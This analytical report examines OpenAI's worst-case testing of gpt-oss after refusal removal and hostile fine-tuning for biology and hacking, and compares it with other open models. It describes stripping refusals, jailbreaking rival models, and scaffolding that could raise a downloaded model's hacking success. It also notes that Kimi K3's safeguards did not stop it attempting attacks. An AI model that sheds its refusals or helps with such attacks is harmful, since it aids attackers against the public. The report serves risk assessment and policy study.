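OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of new biotechnology, on four automated tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with selected pathogens. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting virology experiments. Because gpt-oss cannot process images, OpenAI used only the 101 VCT questions that do not require them. World-class Biology has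 70 open questions on expertise that very few people have.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on the three tests for which the summary of *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* gives both models' scores, averaging 50.1% to o3's 50.4%. It scored higher than o3 on human pathogens (53.6% to 49.0%) and slightly higher on molecular biology (48.8% to 47.5%), but lower on World-class Biology (47.9% to 54.8%). The summary gives no score for o3 on the VCT.

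This is hard to reconcile with the study's abstract, which states without qualification that the fine-tuned model "underperforms" o3. The introduction limits the claim to OpenAI's internal tests. In the model card, OpenAI reports that SecureBio found the fine-tuned model below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". SecureBio's work for OpenAI also included long design problems, tasks for AI agents and manual probing by experts, so this judgement may rest on more than the four tests. OpenAI did not publish scores for the additional work.

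The results are easiest to reconcile if o3's advantage was mostly in debugging protocols. Two of OpenAI's four tests focus on that skill, whereas most of SecureBio's questions are about knowledge, which a model with web access can often look up. A more accurate abstract would have reported that the fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 in biological knowledge and was clearly worse at finding mistakes in laboratory work.

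On the VCT, gpt-oss scored 42.2% with its refusals removed but no browsing or biology training, while the fully trained version scored only 36.4%. The difference is about six questions and could be noise. Still, an attacker can keep several versions and use whichever is best at the task, so the worst case is the highest score any version achieved on each test. OpenAI's comparisons with o3 mostly use the fully trained version.

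SecureBio has kept using these four tests for later models. It has to correct for refusals when it compares models, because two of the strongest closed models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on human pathogens and molecular biology. OpenAI avoided this problem by testing versions of gpt-oss and o3 that did not refuse.

### Why o3 was the yardstick

The study compared gpt-oss with o3, an older model, even though OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology when it released gpt-oss. ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users, had launched on 17 July 2025, 19 days before gpt-oss. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version as High too.

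The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, which was below High, because a model that scores below o3 should be below High as well. Scoring below ChatGPT Agent would not have shown this, because two models can both be over a threshold and still score differently. The researchers also used the helpful-only o3 to represent what an attacker might already get from a closed model by tricking it, or by breaking a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

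The inference depends on o3 being below OpenAI's High threshold, and METR described o3 as close to it. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them in direct comparisons. These results make o3 a risky reference point for "safe to publish", though they do not prove that it could help a novice make a weapon.

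OpenAI had also classified o3 as a hosted model, and then relied on that judgement for a release it could not reverse.

A comparison with ChatGPT Agent would have shown, as the comparison with o3 could not, how far the fine-tuned gpt-oss was from a model that OpenAI thought needed extra protection. That distance matters because OpenAI had not established exactly where the threshold lay. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was treating the model as High as a precaution.

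By that standard, a model can be treated as High without anyone showing that it is. OpenAI could fairly reply that gpt-oss was clearly behind even o3 at debugging, so there was less reason for caution. But the incentives are uncomfortable. OpenAI can treat a closed model as High and still launch it with added safeguards, while treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not releasing it at all. OpenAI therefore had the most to lose from caution with the model it could not recall.

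### Filtering the training data

OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful material from the training data for gpt-oss. It also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

To see whether cutting the biology data had worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which is about as good on general tests but did not have its data cut in the same way. They removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but it did not. The biology scores of gpt-oss were about what one would expect from its general ability.

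The researchers concluded that filtering had not brought "easy wins". They also saw a possible benefit. If removing biology data did little to weaken a model, an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

The experiment is too weak to settle either point. The two models differed in other respects, so it was not a controlled comparison. It also mainly tested the effect of having less biology data rather than of removing a dangerous subject altogether. A model trained on half of a large collection of biology texts will probably still see most of the important facts, because texts repeat each other. The researchers list as a limitation that restoring the documents they had filtered out could make the model more dangerous. That is consistent with their result only if those documents matter more than the ones they lost by halving the datasets.

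O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which also appeared in August 2025. As *The Open-Weight Problem* recounts, they removed material related to biological risk from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models scored close to random chance on tests of that subject. In the paper's full title, they call the safeguard "tamper-resistant", meaning hard to remove with further training.

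The two studies are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues set out to remove a subject and tested models trained for that purpose, while OpenAI compared two of its existing products. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also about one-seventeenth the size of gpt-oss-120b. A larger reasoning model may be able to use general biology to work out some of what it has not read, and one with web access can look it up. *Deep Ignorance* shows that thorough filtering can work in small models, but neither study shows whether it would have worked for gpt-oss.

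OpenAI had no evidence that filtering had made gpt-oss measurably safer. Its argument that the model was below the High threshold therefore had to rest on the model's poor scores at debugging protocols, not on a protection built into the weights.

### How the study could be wrong

OpenAI's researchers list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training dataset was fairly small and did not cover all the relevant skills. They gave the model only basic tools, whereas other researchers had got better results with software that helps a model track its progress and divide work among several agents. They also did not try further pre-training, the stage at which a model learns most of its facts. They thought this might help because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

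These limitations all suggest that the study underestimated the worst case, and the first two become more serious with time. OpenAI used o3 to put the mistakes into its practice protocols. Someone modifying gpt-oss now can use newer models to produce training data and better software to run the modified model.

Other weaknesses could lead to errors in either direction. Some of the scores have margins of error several points wide, and most of the tests are only proxies. The researchers acknowledge that they did not consider how often a model makes things up. Such fabrications could make gpt-oss less useful to an attacker than its scores suggest. OpenAI reports in the model card that the released gpt-oss-120b, without web access, gave wrong answers to 78% of questions on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. A novice following its instructions in a laboratory would often be unable to tell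 which were wrong.

The researchers wrote that if capabilities keep improving at a similar pace, even small open models may reach the High threshold in future. They suggested that continued releases would then need new methods, such as making models resist harmful fine-tuning, and wider investment in society's defences against biological and other threats.

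## Testing a hostile fine-tune of gpt-oss: cybersecurity

OpenAI also trained a version of gpt-oss-120b for hacking, but the training barely improved its performance. OpenAI considered none of its models close to High in cybersecurity, so the researchers compared this version only with o3.

OpenAI expected most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. Such attackers need a model that does the work itself rather than one that helps a person write code, so OpenAI tested gpt-oss as an agent. A program gave the model access to a Linux computer with common hacking tools, ran the model's commands and returned the output.

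### The challenges and the ranges

In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the solver must break into a prepared system to find a hidden string. OpenAI took its CTFs from public competitions and sorted most of them into high school, collegiate and professional levels. It trained the model on 264 challenges from the two lower levels and an unsorted group. Their subjects included cryptography, web applications, forensics and the analysis of compiled programs. OpenAI kept the professional challenges for the final test and used Cybench, a separate public set, to decide when to stop training.

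The model could browse the web, where solutions to old competition challenges are often available. The researchers blocked sites that carried solutions, any page containing the hidden string, and most pages naming the challenge, and they saw no cheating.

A cyber range is an emulated computer network in which a model must chain many steps into a complete attack. OpenAI used five ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. In one easy range, the model must exploit a badly written web server to get cloud credentials, then use them to change a network rule that blocks access to the target. In the medium range, it must move between several of an online shop's machines and exploit several weaknesses along the way.

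OpenAI reports in the model card that it ran each CTF 16 times and each range 30 times. Its main measure was pass@12, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in 12 attempts. It also ran easier versions of the ranges, in which the model received a rough plan or part of the solution code.

OpenAI had no human baseline for these tests but expected a security professional to solve all the ranges and most of the CTFs. It treated a low score as a strong sign that a model lacked skills needed for autonomous attacks.

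### Results

*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional CTFs, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. The researchers emphasise that every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, whereas the model card describes the results as "comparable". "Comparable" seems fairer, since the researchers warn that their cyber tests are especially noisy.

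The published intervals also understate the uncertainty. The researchers call them 95% intervals, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers 90%. The researchers calculated them by resampling the attempts at each challenge while keeping the challenges the same, so the intervals account for luck in those attempts but not for OpenAI's choice of challenges.

Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges. The paper says all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", which implies that some then succeeded, but OpenAI's model card says no model solved any scenario with or without hints. This discrepancy matters because a score of zero doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding, and the results with hints could have shown that.

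Thirty failures on a single range are also compatible with a true success rate of up to nearly 10%. At a rate of 2%, a model would fail all 30 attempts more often than not, but an attacker who could try several hundred times would almost certainly succeed.

### Why the training helped so little

Removing refusals and adding web access produced most of the improvement in biology, but neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. After training, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing found something useful only 4% of the time.

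Most of the failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model misjudged how long its tools would run, wasted time on slow commands, used tools incorrectly and overlooked hints. It also gave up on promising approaches too soon, sometimes guessing the answer instead. The researchers were not surprised that more hacking exercises failed to correct these habits, given how much training gpt-oss had already had.

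They also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3, after having it reword those attempts to resemble its own writing. In another method, they had the model propose several next steps each time and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

This is decent evidence that a quick round of specialised training would not make gpt-oss much better at hacking, but weaker evidence about what a determined team with better training data could achieve. The training set was strong on cryptography but contained no real "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Finding such flaws is one of the two ways a model can reach the High level in OpenAI's framework.

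### What repeated attempts add

An attacker can also run the model repeatedly until an attempt succeeds. METR had rated as urgent a recommendation that OpenAI show how scores change with more test-time compute. For CTFs, the researchers plotted pass@k, the share of challenges the model solves at least once in k attempts.

If every challenge has the same success rate p and attempts are independent, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1-p)^k, so pass@k is 1-(1-p)^k. If p is 10%, 12 attempts per challenge solve about 72% of the challenges, and it takes 14 to exceed 75%.

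Real curves are flatter because some challenges are harder than others. A model that succeeds half the time on half of the challenges and never on the rest has an average success rate of 25%. The formula predicts a score of 97% after 12 attempts, but the actual score would be 50%, and more attempts would hardly raise it.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of two later models on expert-level cyber tasks show the same effect. OpenAI published the results alongside GPT-5.5. The values in the third column below come from applying the simple formula to the score for one attempt.

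| Model | One attempt | Five attempts, by the formula | Five attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 97.6% | 71.4% |

The margins of error are wide, between 13 and 20 points, but both models gained less from repetition than the formula predicts.

To allow for this, OpenAI's researchers replaced k in the formula with k^α, where α measures how much each new attempt adds. An α of 1 gives the simple formula. If α is 0.5 and p is again 10%, reaching 75% takes about 170 attempts instead of 14. The researchers fitted this curve to gpt-oss's results on professional CTFs and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75%.

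The researchers call this a naive estimate, and it is a long extrapolation. If they fitted the curve to the 16 attempts per challenge described in the model card, 367 attempts is more than twenty times as many as they had data for. The formula also assumes that the model will eventually solve every challenge. If more than a quarter of the professional CTFs are too hard for it, no number of attempts will bring it to 75%.

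### Who could afford 367 attempts

OpenAI's researchers thought that well-resourced attackers might be able to make this many attempts in isolated test environments, for example when searching open-source code for flaws. On live systems, they thought the need for so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden. OpenAI's Fouad Matin said similarly of brute-force attacks by later models that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily" (quoted in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*).

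The distinction between offline and live attacks is sound, but an offline attacker may not need many resources. If an attempt took an hour on a single graphics processor and cost $2, then 367 attempts at one target would cost about $730. Many individuals and small criminal groups could afford that. Searching thousands of programs this way would cost far more, but an attacker doesn't need to succeed against three-quarters of them, since a single serious flaw in widely used software may be enough. Such a search would also be hard to detect because OpenAI cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

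### Better software for the same weights

If gpt-oss failed mainly because it was a poor agent, better software around the model might make up for some of its weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that the model's cyber scores were probably lower bounds for this reason.

OpenAI's CTF scores rose quickly in the months after the release. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. These figures may not be directly comparable with the gpt-oss results, because OpenAI revised its set of challenges in July 2025 and the gpt-oss researchers write that they used the tests reported for o3 in April.

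OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to the model's ability to work for longer. A language model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and the long logs that hacking tools produce soon fill it. Codex-Max uses compaction to carry its work from one window to the next, and OpenAI let it use up to ten windows in the cyber tests. It passed four of the five ranges on which gpt-oss had scored zero, and OpenAI later listed it as passing the fifth too. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts.

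Compaction depends on both software and training. Anyone can write a program that prompts gpt-oss to summarise its progress when its context window of about 131,000 tokens is nearly full, then starts a new window with the summary. But OpenAI trained Codex-Max to work this way, and someone using gpt-oss would have to do without that training or attempt it themselves.

Outside tests of Codex-Max do not settle how much the compaction software contributed. The security firm Irregular, which did not make full use of compaction, found the model about as good at hacking as GPT-5 or slightly worse. Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. This would be consistent with compaction contributing a lot, although Irregular used different challenges from OpenAI. But METR tried the compaction software on its own tasks,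 which did not focus on hacking, and found no significant improvement.

Better software can also change how models compare. OpenAI had found GPT-5 about equal to o3 on CTFs. But de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that it did far better than earlier models on their company's platform for automated security testing. The platform divides the work among specialised agents, gives them tools designed for language models and coordinates them through a central program. GPT-5 solved 79% of XBOW's internal tests, compared with 55% for the company's previous combination of models from Anthropic and Google.

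XBOW sells this platform, and its experiment compared different models on it, not GPT-5 with and without it. Even so, the result suggests that a model's score with basic tools can be a poor guide to its performance with better ones. However, gpt-oss would not necessarily benefit as much as GPT-5. De Moor and Ziegler had seen little improvement with o3, and some early reasoning models did worse on the platform because they theorised about a target instead of exploring it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods similar to those it used for o3, so gpt-oss may have the same limitation.

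People who run downloaded weights can improve the model's performance with software that enforces time limits, corrects badly formed commands, divides a task among several copies and supplies better tools. Software can also restart a model that gives up too soon, which was a common failure of gpt-oss. OpenAI reports that when Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model, it restarted the agent whenever the agent stopped before solving a challenge. The same remedy would work on a downloaded copy of gpt-oss, at least to the extent that its first attempt was on the right track.

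More compute can also help. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 kept improving on short tasks up to the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, about 380 times gpt-oss's context window. A weaker model may stop improving much earlier.

Downloaded copies of gpt-oss do not gain the additional knowledge and skill of newer closed models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios and found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of Irregular's long scenarios. An attacker could try to train gpt-oss on a stronger model's work, but OpenAI's experiment with the precursor of o3 suggests that simple imitation is not enough.

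Better software would have to improve gpt-oss a great deal for it to reach OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI rated Codex-Max below High even though it scored 76% on CTF challenges, so the cyber finding has a much wider margin than the biology one. But OpenAI gave Codex-Max that rating partly because it made too many mistakes for large-scale operations, where consistency helps an attacker avoid detection. That reason is weaker for an open model, because someone searching for flaws offline can discard failed attempts and pay only for the computing time.

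## Comparison with models that are already public

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, even if it was below the High threshold. This marginal risk depends on which other models people can already download.

### Marginal and absolute risk

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

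marginal risk = E(harm | release) − E(harm | no release)

Suppose attackers using existing models would cause expected losses of $100 million a year, and one more public model would raise that to $103 million. The new model's marginal risk is $3 million a year. Its absolute risk is the expected loss if attackers had only that model, which would be close to $100 million a year if it could support nearly all the same attacks.

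The two measures differ most when models can replace each other. If two equally capable models are public, each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no harm, although the two together account for all of it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release would "increase or decrease" a risk relative to existing alternatives. Marginal risk can be negative if a model helps defenders more than attackers. The report also notes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness in terms of marginal risk.

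The idea comes from the policy debate about open models. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* urged people to compare open models with closed models or older technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned this into a six-step procedure. An evaluator specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk, estimates the existing defences, presents evidence of the risk the weights would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

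OpenAI did only part of this for gpt-oss. Its researchers acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, so their comparison does not cover defences. They also asked whether gpt-oss went beyond other open models, whereas the 2024 paper compared open models with closed ones and with tools such as web search.

The best argument for considering marginal risk is that withholding a model protects people only if attackers can't download an equivalent. If they can, withholding it gives up the model's benefits and prevents very little harm. Without a baseline, almost any useful tool looks dangerous, including a search engine. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* examined seven kinds of misuse attributed to open models and found that the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several.

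However, a finding of low marginal risk can go out of date, and the paper warned that the risk would change as models and defences did. One of its examples of low marginal risk was the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities. In October 2026, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described that month as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise.

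### How gpt-oss compared with other open models

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, an updated version of R1. Partway through the assessment, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, and OpenAI added both. The table summarises the results from *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with other open models |
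|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Within the margin of error of all three |
| ProtocolQA | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Ahead of all three by a statistically significant margin, as was the original gpt-oss |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing; no results for the other two |

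The researchers write that the fine-tuned model was generally the most capable of the open models. In the model card, OpenAI emphasises that no single open model consistently outperformed the others. Both descriptions fit the results, but the first suggests a clearer lead for the fine-tuned model.

OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss is below High depends heavily on the model's weakness at debugging laboratory protocols. But on TroubleshootingBench, which tests this skill with protocols that can't be found online, gpt-oss was the best open model. OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss adds little risk beyond models that are already public is therefore weakest for the same skill that best supports its below-High finding.

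The release of two other companies' models also strengthened the case for publishing gpt-oss, without any change to gpt-oss itself. SecureBio finished its work before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were available, and OpenAI concluded from its own follow-up tests that these models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished its assessment before they came out, its main evidence would have been a lead over DeepSeek.

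Test scores also don't measure how many people will use a model. The researchers mention that models may differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune, and gpt-oss-120b needs only one graphics processor. CAISI, a centre for testing AI at the US standards agency NIST, later examined Kimi K2 Thinking, a successor to Kimi K2. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as gpt-oss had a month after its own release. For casual misuse, a capable model that few people use is a poor substitute for a popular one, though popularity would matter less to a determined attacker.

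In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, which is closed, so it did not show that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do. CAISI's later results suggest that a comparison with open models would have been less reassuring than in biology, because gpt-oss seems to be considerably better at hacking than DeepSeek R1-0528. On Cybench, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and DeepSeek scored 35.5%. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws in web applications, they scored 42.2% and 36.0%. CAISI's table does not include Qwen3 Thinking or the original Kimi K2, so one of them may have been closer to gpt-oss.

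### Only gpt-oss received hostile fine-tuning

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models to be dangerous or give them the same browsing software. When those models refused to answer, OpenAI used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. To estimate what DeepSeek R1 could do with web access, it tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1.

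Let G and R be the scores of gpt-oss and a rival as released, and let g and r be the amounts that hostile fine-tuning and better tools add to each. OpenAI measured

(G + g) − R

but an attacker who can modify either model cares about

(G + g) − (R + r).

The measured gap is therefore too large by r. If both models would gain equally, the true gap is G − R, the difference between the models as released. The researchers also made that comparison, without browsing, and found that another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests.

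This asymmetry supports OpenAI's conclusion, because the other models' worst-case capability is higher than their scores show. The researchers argue that a model that beats gpt-oss despite the handicap really is more capable. The argument is sound, but it does not explain gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench. The original gpt-oss was already significantly ahead on that test, and browsing and biology training together raised its score by less than three points. To catch up, the other models would have to gain more from fine-tuning than gpt-oss did.

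If OpenAI underestimated the other models, one of them may already have been closer to High than anyone had shown. That would strengthen the marginal case for publishing gpt-oss, because a new model adds less risk when the public models are already more dangerous. Someone concerned with total harm would instead want to know how dangerous those models become after the same fine-tuning.

### How small steps add up

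The ratchet problem is that small advances can add up over successive releases. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, each scoring three points above the previous best on a test of dangerous ability. Each developer reports that its model does not significantly advance the frontier, but after the tenth release the frontier has risen by thirty points.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7% on TroubleshootingBench. If each successor scored three points higher than the model before it, the fourth would score 37.7%, above the 36.4% expert score that OpenAI uses as its indicative threshold, and the tenth would score 55.7%. An absolute test would flag the fourth successor for closer examination, but a test that compared each model only with its predecessor would flag none of them.

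gpt-oss led DeepSeek by three to five points on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI judged the overall marginal risk to be minimal. Steps of this size from one open-weight release to the next are therefore realistic.

Small differences in score are also hard to detect. If two models each answer about half of n questions correctly, and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.5/n). With 100 questions, this is about 7 points, so the gap would have to be about 14 points to be significant at the 95% level. Detecting a three-point gap would take about 2,100 questions. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, but ProtocolQA has only 108 questions and the text-only virology test has 101. A rule against "significant" advances is therefore easier to satisfy with a smaller test, which is a flaw in a safety rule. OpenAI did not say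 how large an advance would have been significant.

The researchers write that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could push open models to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements".

One remedy is to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses in its High threshold for biology. But a developer that does this may have to withhold a model even when anyone can already download an equivalent one.

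One argument for small steps is that they give society time to adapt. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot argues that capabilities should spread gradually. That is reasonable if defences improve between releases, but a comparison of scores does not show whether they have, and ten small steps would pass it whether they took ten years or ten months.

### Which finding carried the decision

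The finding that gpt-oss was below High was decisive because that is the test in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says it also chose to compare the model with other open models because it planned to publish the weights. This comparison covered only biology, so it could not have justified the release in cybersecurity or self-improvement. If OpenAI had found the model to be High, the comparison would not have been enough to justify the release, except perhaps under the framework's provisions on other companies' releases.

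The researchers say they gave relative harm more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do little about an open model after release. That lack of control seems at least as good a reason to demand a wider margin below the High threshold.

### Kimi K3 and the rising baseline

The open models that OpenAI used for comparison are now far behind newer ones. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before the weights were public. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack.

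TechInformed reports that K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. K3 did not get as far as running code of its own choice in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. NIST points out that the estimate of K3's overall ability was uncertain because it came from this one benchmark. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

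Irregular tested K3 on its own hardware. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, says K3 was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack and solved challenges involving several machines. gpt-oss had failed at this kind of work a year earlier, although it was tested on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which differ from Irregular's tests.

In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes a test of GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

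### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training after the initial stage. According to Maier, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as that training increased. Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

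Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test that uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to gain the ability to run any code it likes. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
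|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without the removal, the model would have been about five points ahead of DeepSeek's open model instead of about five points behind it. But the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. The comparison does not show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by training the model on security material.

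AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal standard, despite the word "absolute". Maier explains that Moonshot justified the release by saying K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that rule, the permitted level of danger rises as closed models improve.

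### The gap between open and closed models

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the method and the subject.

| Source | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

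On Raschka's measure, the lag grows each day until a better open model comes out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were published, compared with 95 days for K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 at release. These figures include only public models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the comparison. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public data, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. A developer who relies on public benchmarks may therefore overestimate how capable existing open models are and underestimate what its own release would add.

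Some supporters of open models see the lag as protection. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an earlier post on Lambert's blog, called it "a total blessing" that capabilities take 6 to 18 months to go from appearing inside a closed lab to being reproduced in the open. The estimates above count from public release, not from the first private version, so they should be somewhat shorter. Two or three months is still little time to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

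### What a marginal-risk test would permit today

If the baseline is the best open model, a marginal test would now permit the release of models far more capable than gpt-oss. On Raschka's index, the open model K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the start of September 2026. OpenAI treats the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, but GPT-5 is more than a year older than Claude Fable 5.1, and releasing its weights would no longer raise the general ability of the best open models.

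General ability is an imperfect guide to biological skill, so OpenAI would need to test the current open models on the same biology questions before drawing that conclusion. It should also fine-tune them to avoid repeating the asymmetry in the gpt-oss study. But if biological skill has roughly kept pace with general ability, a marginal test would allow OpenAI to publish a model that should stay closed under its absolute threshold.

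Using closed models as the baseline, as Moonshot did, is even more permissive and exaggerates what attackers already have. TechInformed notes that the American closed models in the assessment of K3 ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, whereas the public versions have them on. A fair comparison would estimate what attackers can get from a closed model despite its filters and account bans. OpenAI's use of a version of o3 that did not refuse has a similar problem, although the researchers presented it as an upper bound.

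A model's size also affects how many people can use it. Few people can run K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on their own hardware. If a developer published an equally capable model that ran on a laptop, many more people could use those capabilities, but the model would still pass a marginal test based only on scores because it would score no higher than K3.

The American company Thinking Machines says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it assessed its Inkling models mainly by asking whether their weights would add material risk beyond existing open models. It warns that a finding of no advance is not enough by itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that a comparison at the time of release cannot determine how much harm a model will eventually cause, partly because others may fine-tune it later.

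In August 2025, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below its High threshold and also passed the comparison with public models, so it did not have to choose between the two tests. A model like GPT-5 may now pass only the comparison. Keeping its weights private would respect the High threshold but might prevent little harm, while publishing them would make the threshold depend on what the least cautious developer had already released.

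## What Google reports about Gemma

Google has not published a study of Gemma fine-tuned for harmful use, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. It has also published fewer dangerous-capability results with each generation. In 2024, it reported Gemma 2's scores for hacking and several other skills. It reported no results on weapons or hacking for Gemma 4, which is far more capable.

### Safety results for three generations

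The table compares the safety sections of Google's technical reports.

| Subject | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Gemma 4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN knowledge | "Low", no scores | "Low", no scores | No result |
| Hacking | Scores | No result | No result |
| Finding flaws in code | Scores | No result | No result |
| Self-proliferation (setting up AI agents on other machines and getting the resources to run them) | Scores | No result | No result |
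| Persuasion | Scores | No result | No result |
| Content policies, such as those on hate speech | Fewer violations than before | Few violations | "Minimal" violations |

Google tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges. It also tested several closed Gemini models on the same sets, though not necessarily with the same tools or number of attempts.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (easiest) | Google's own challenges | Hack the Box (hardest) |
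|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28 of 76 | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 of 76 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34 of 76 | 1 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

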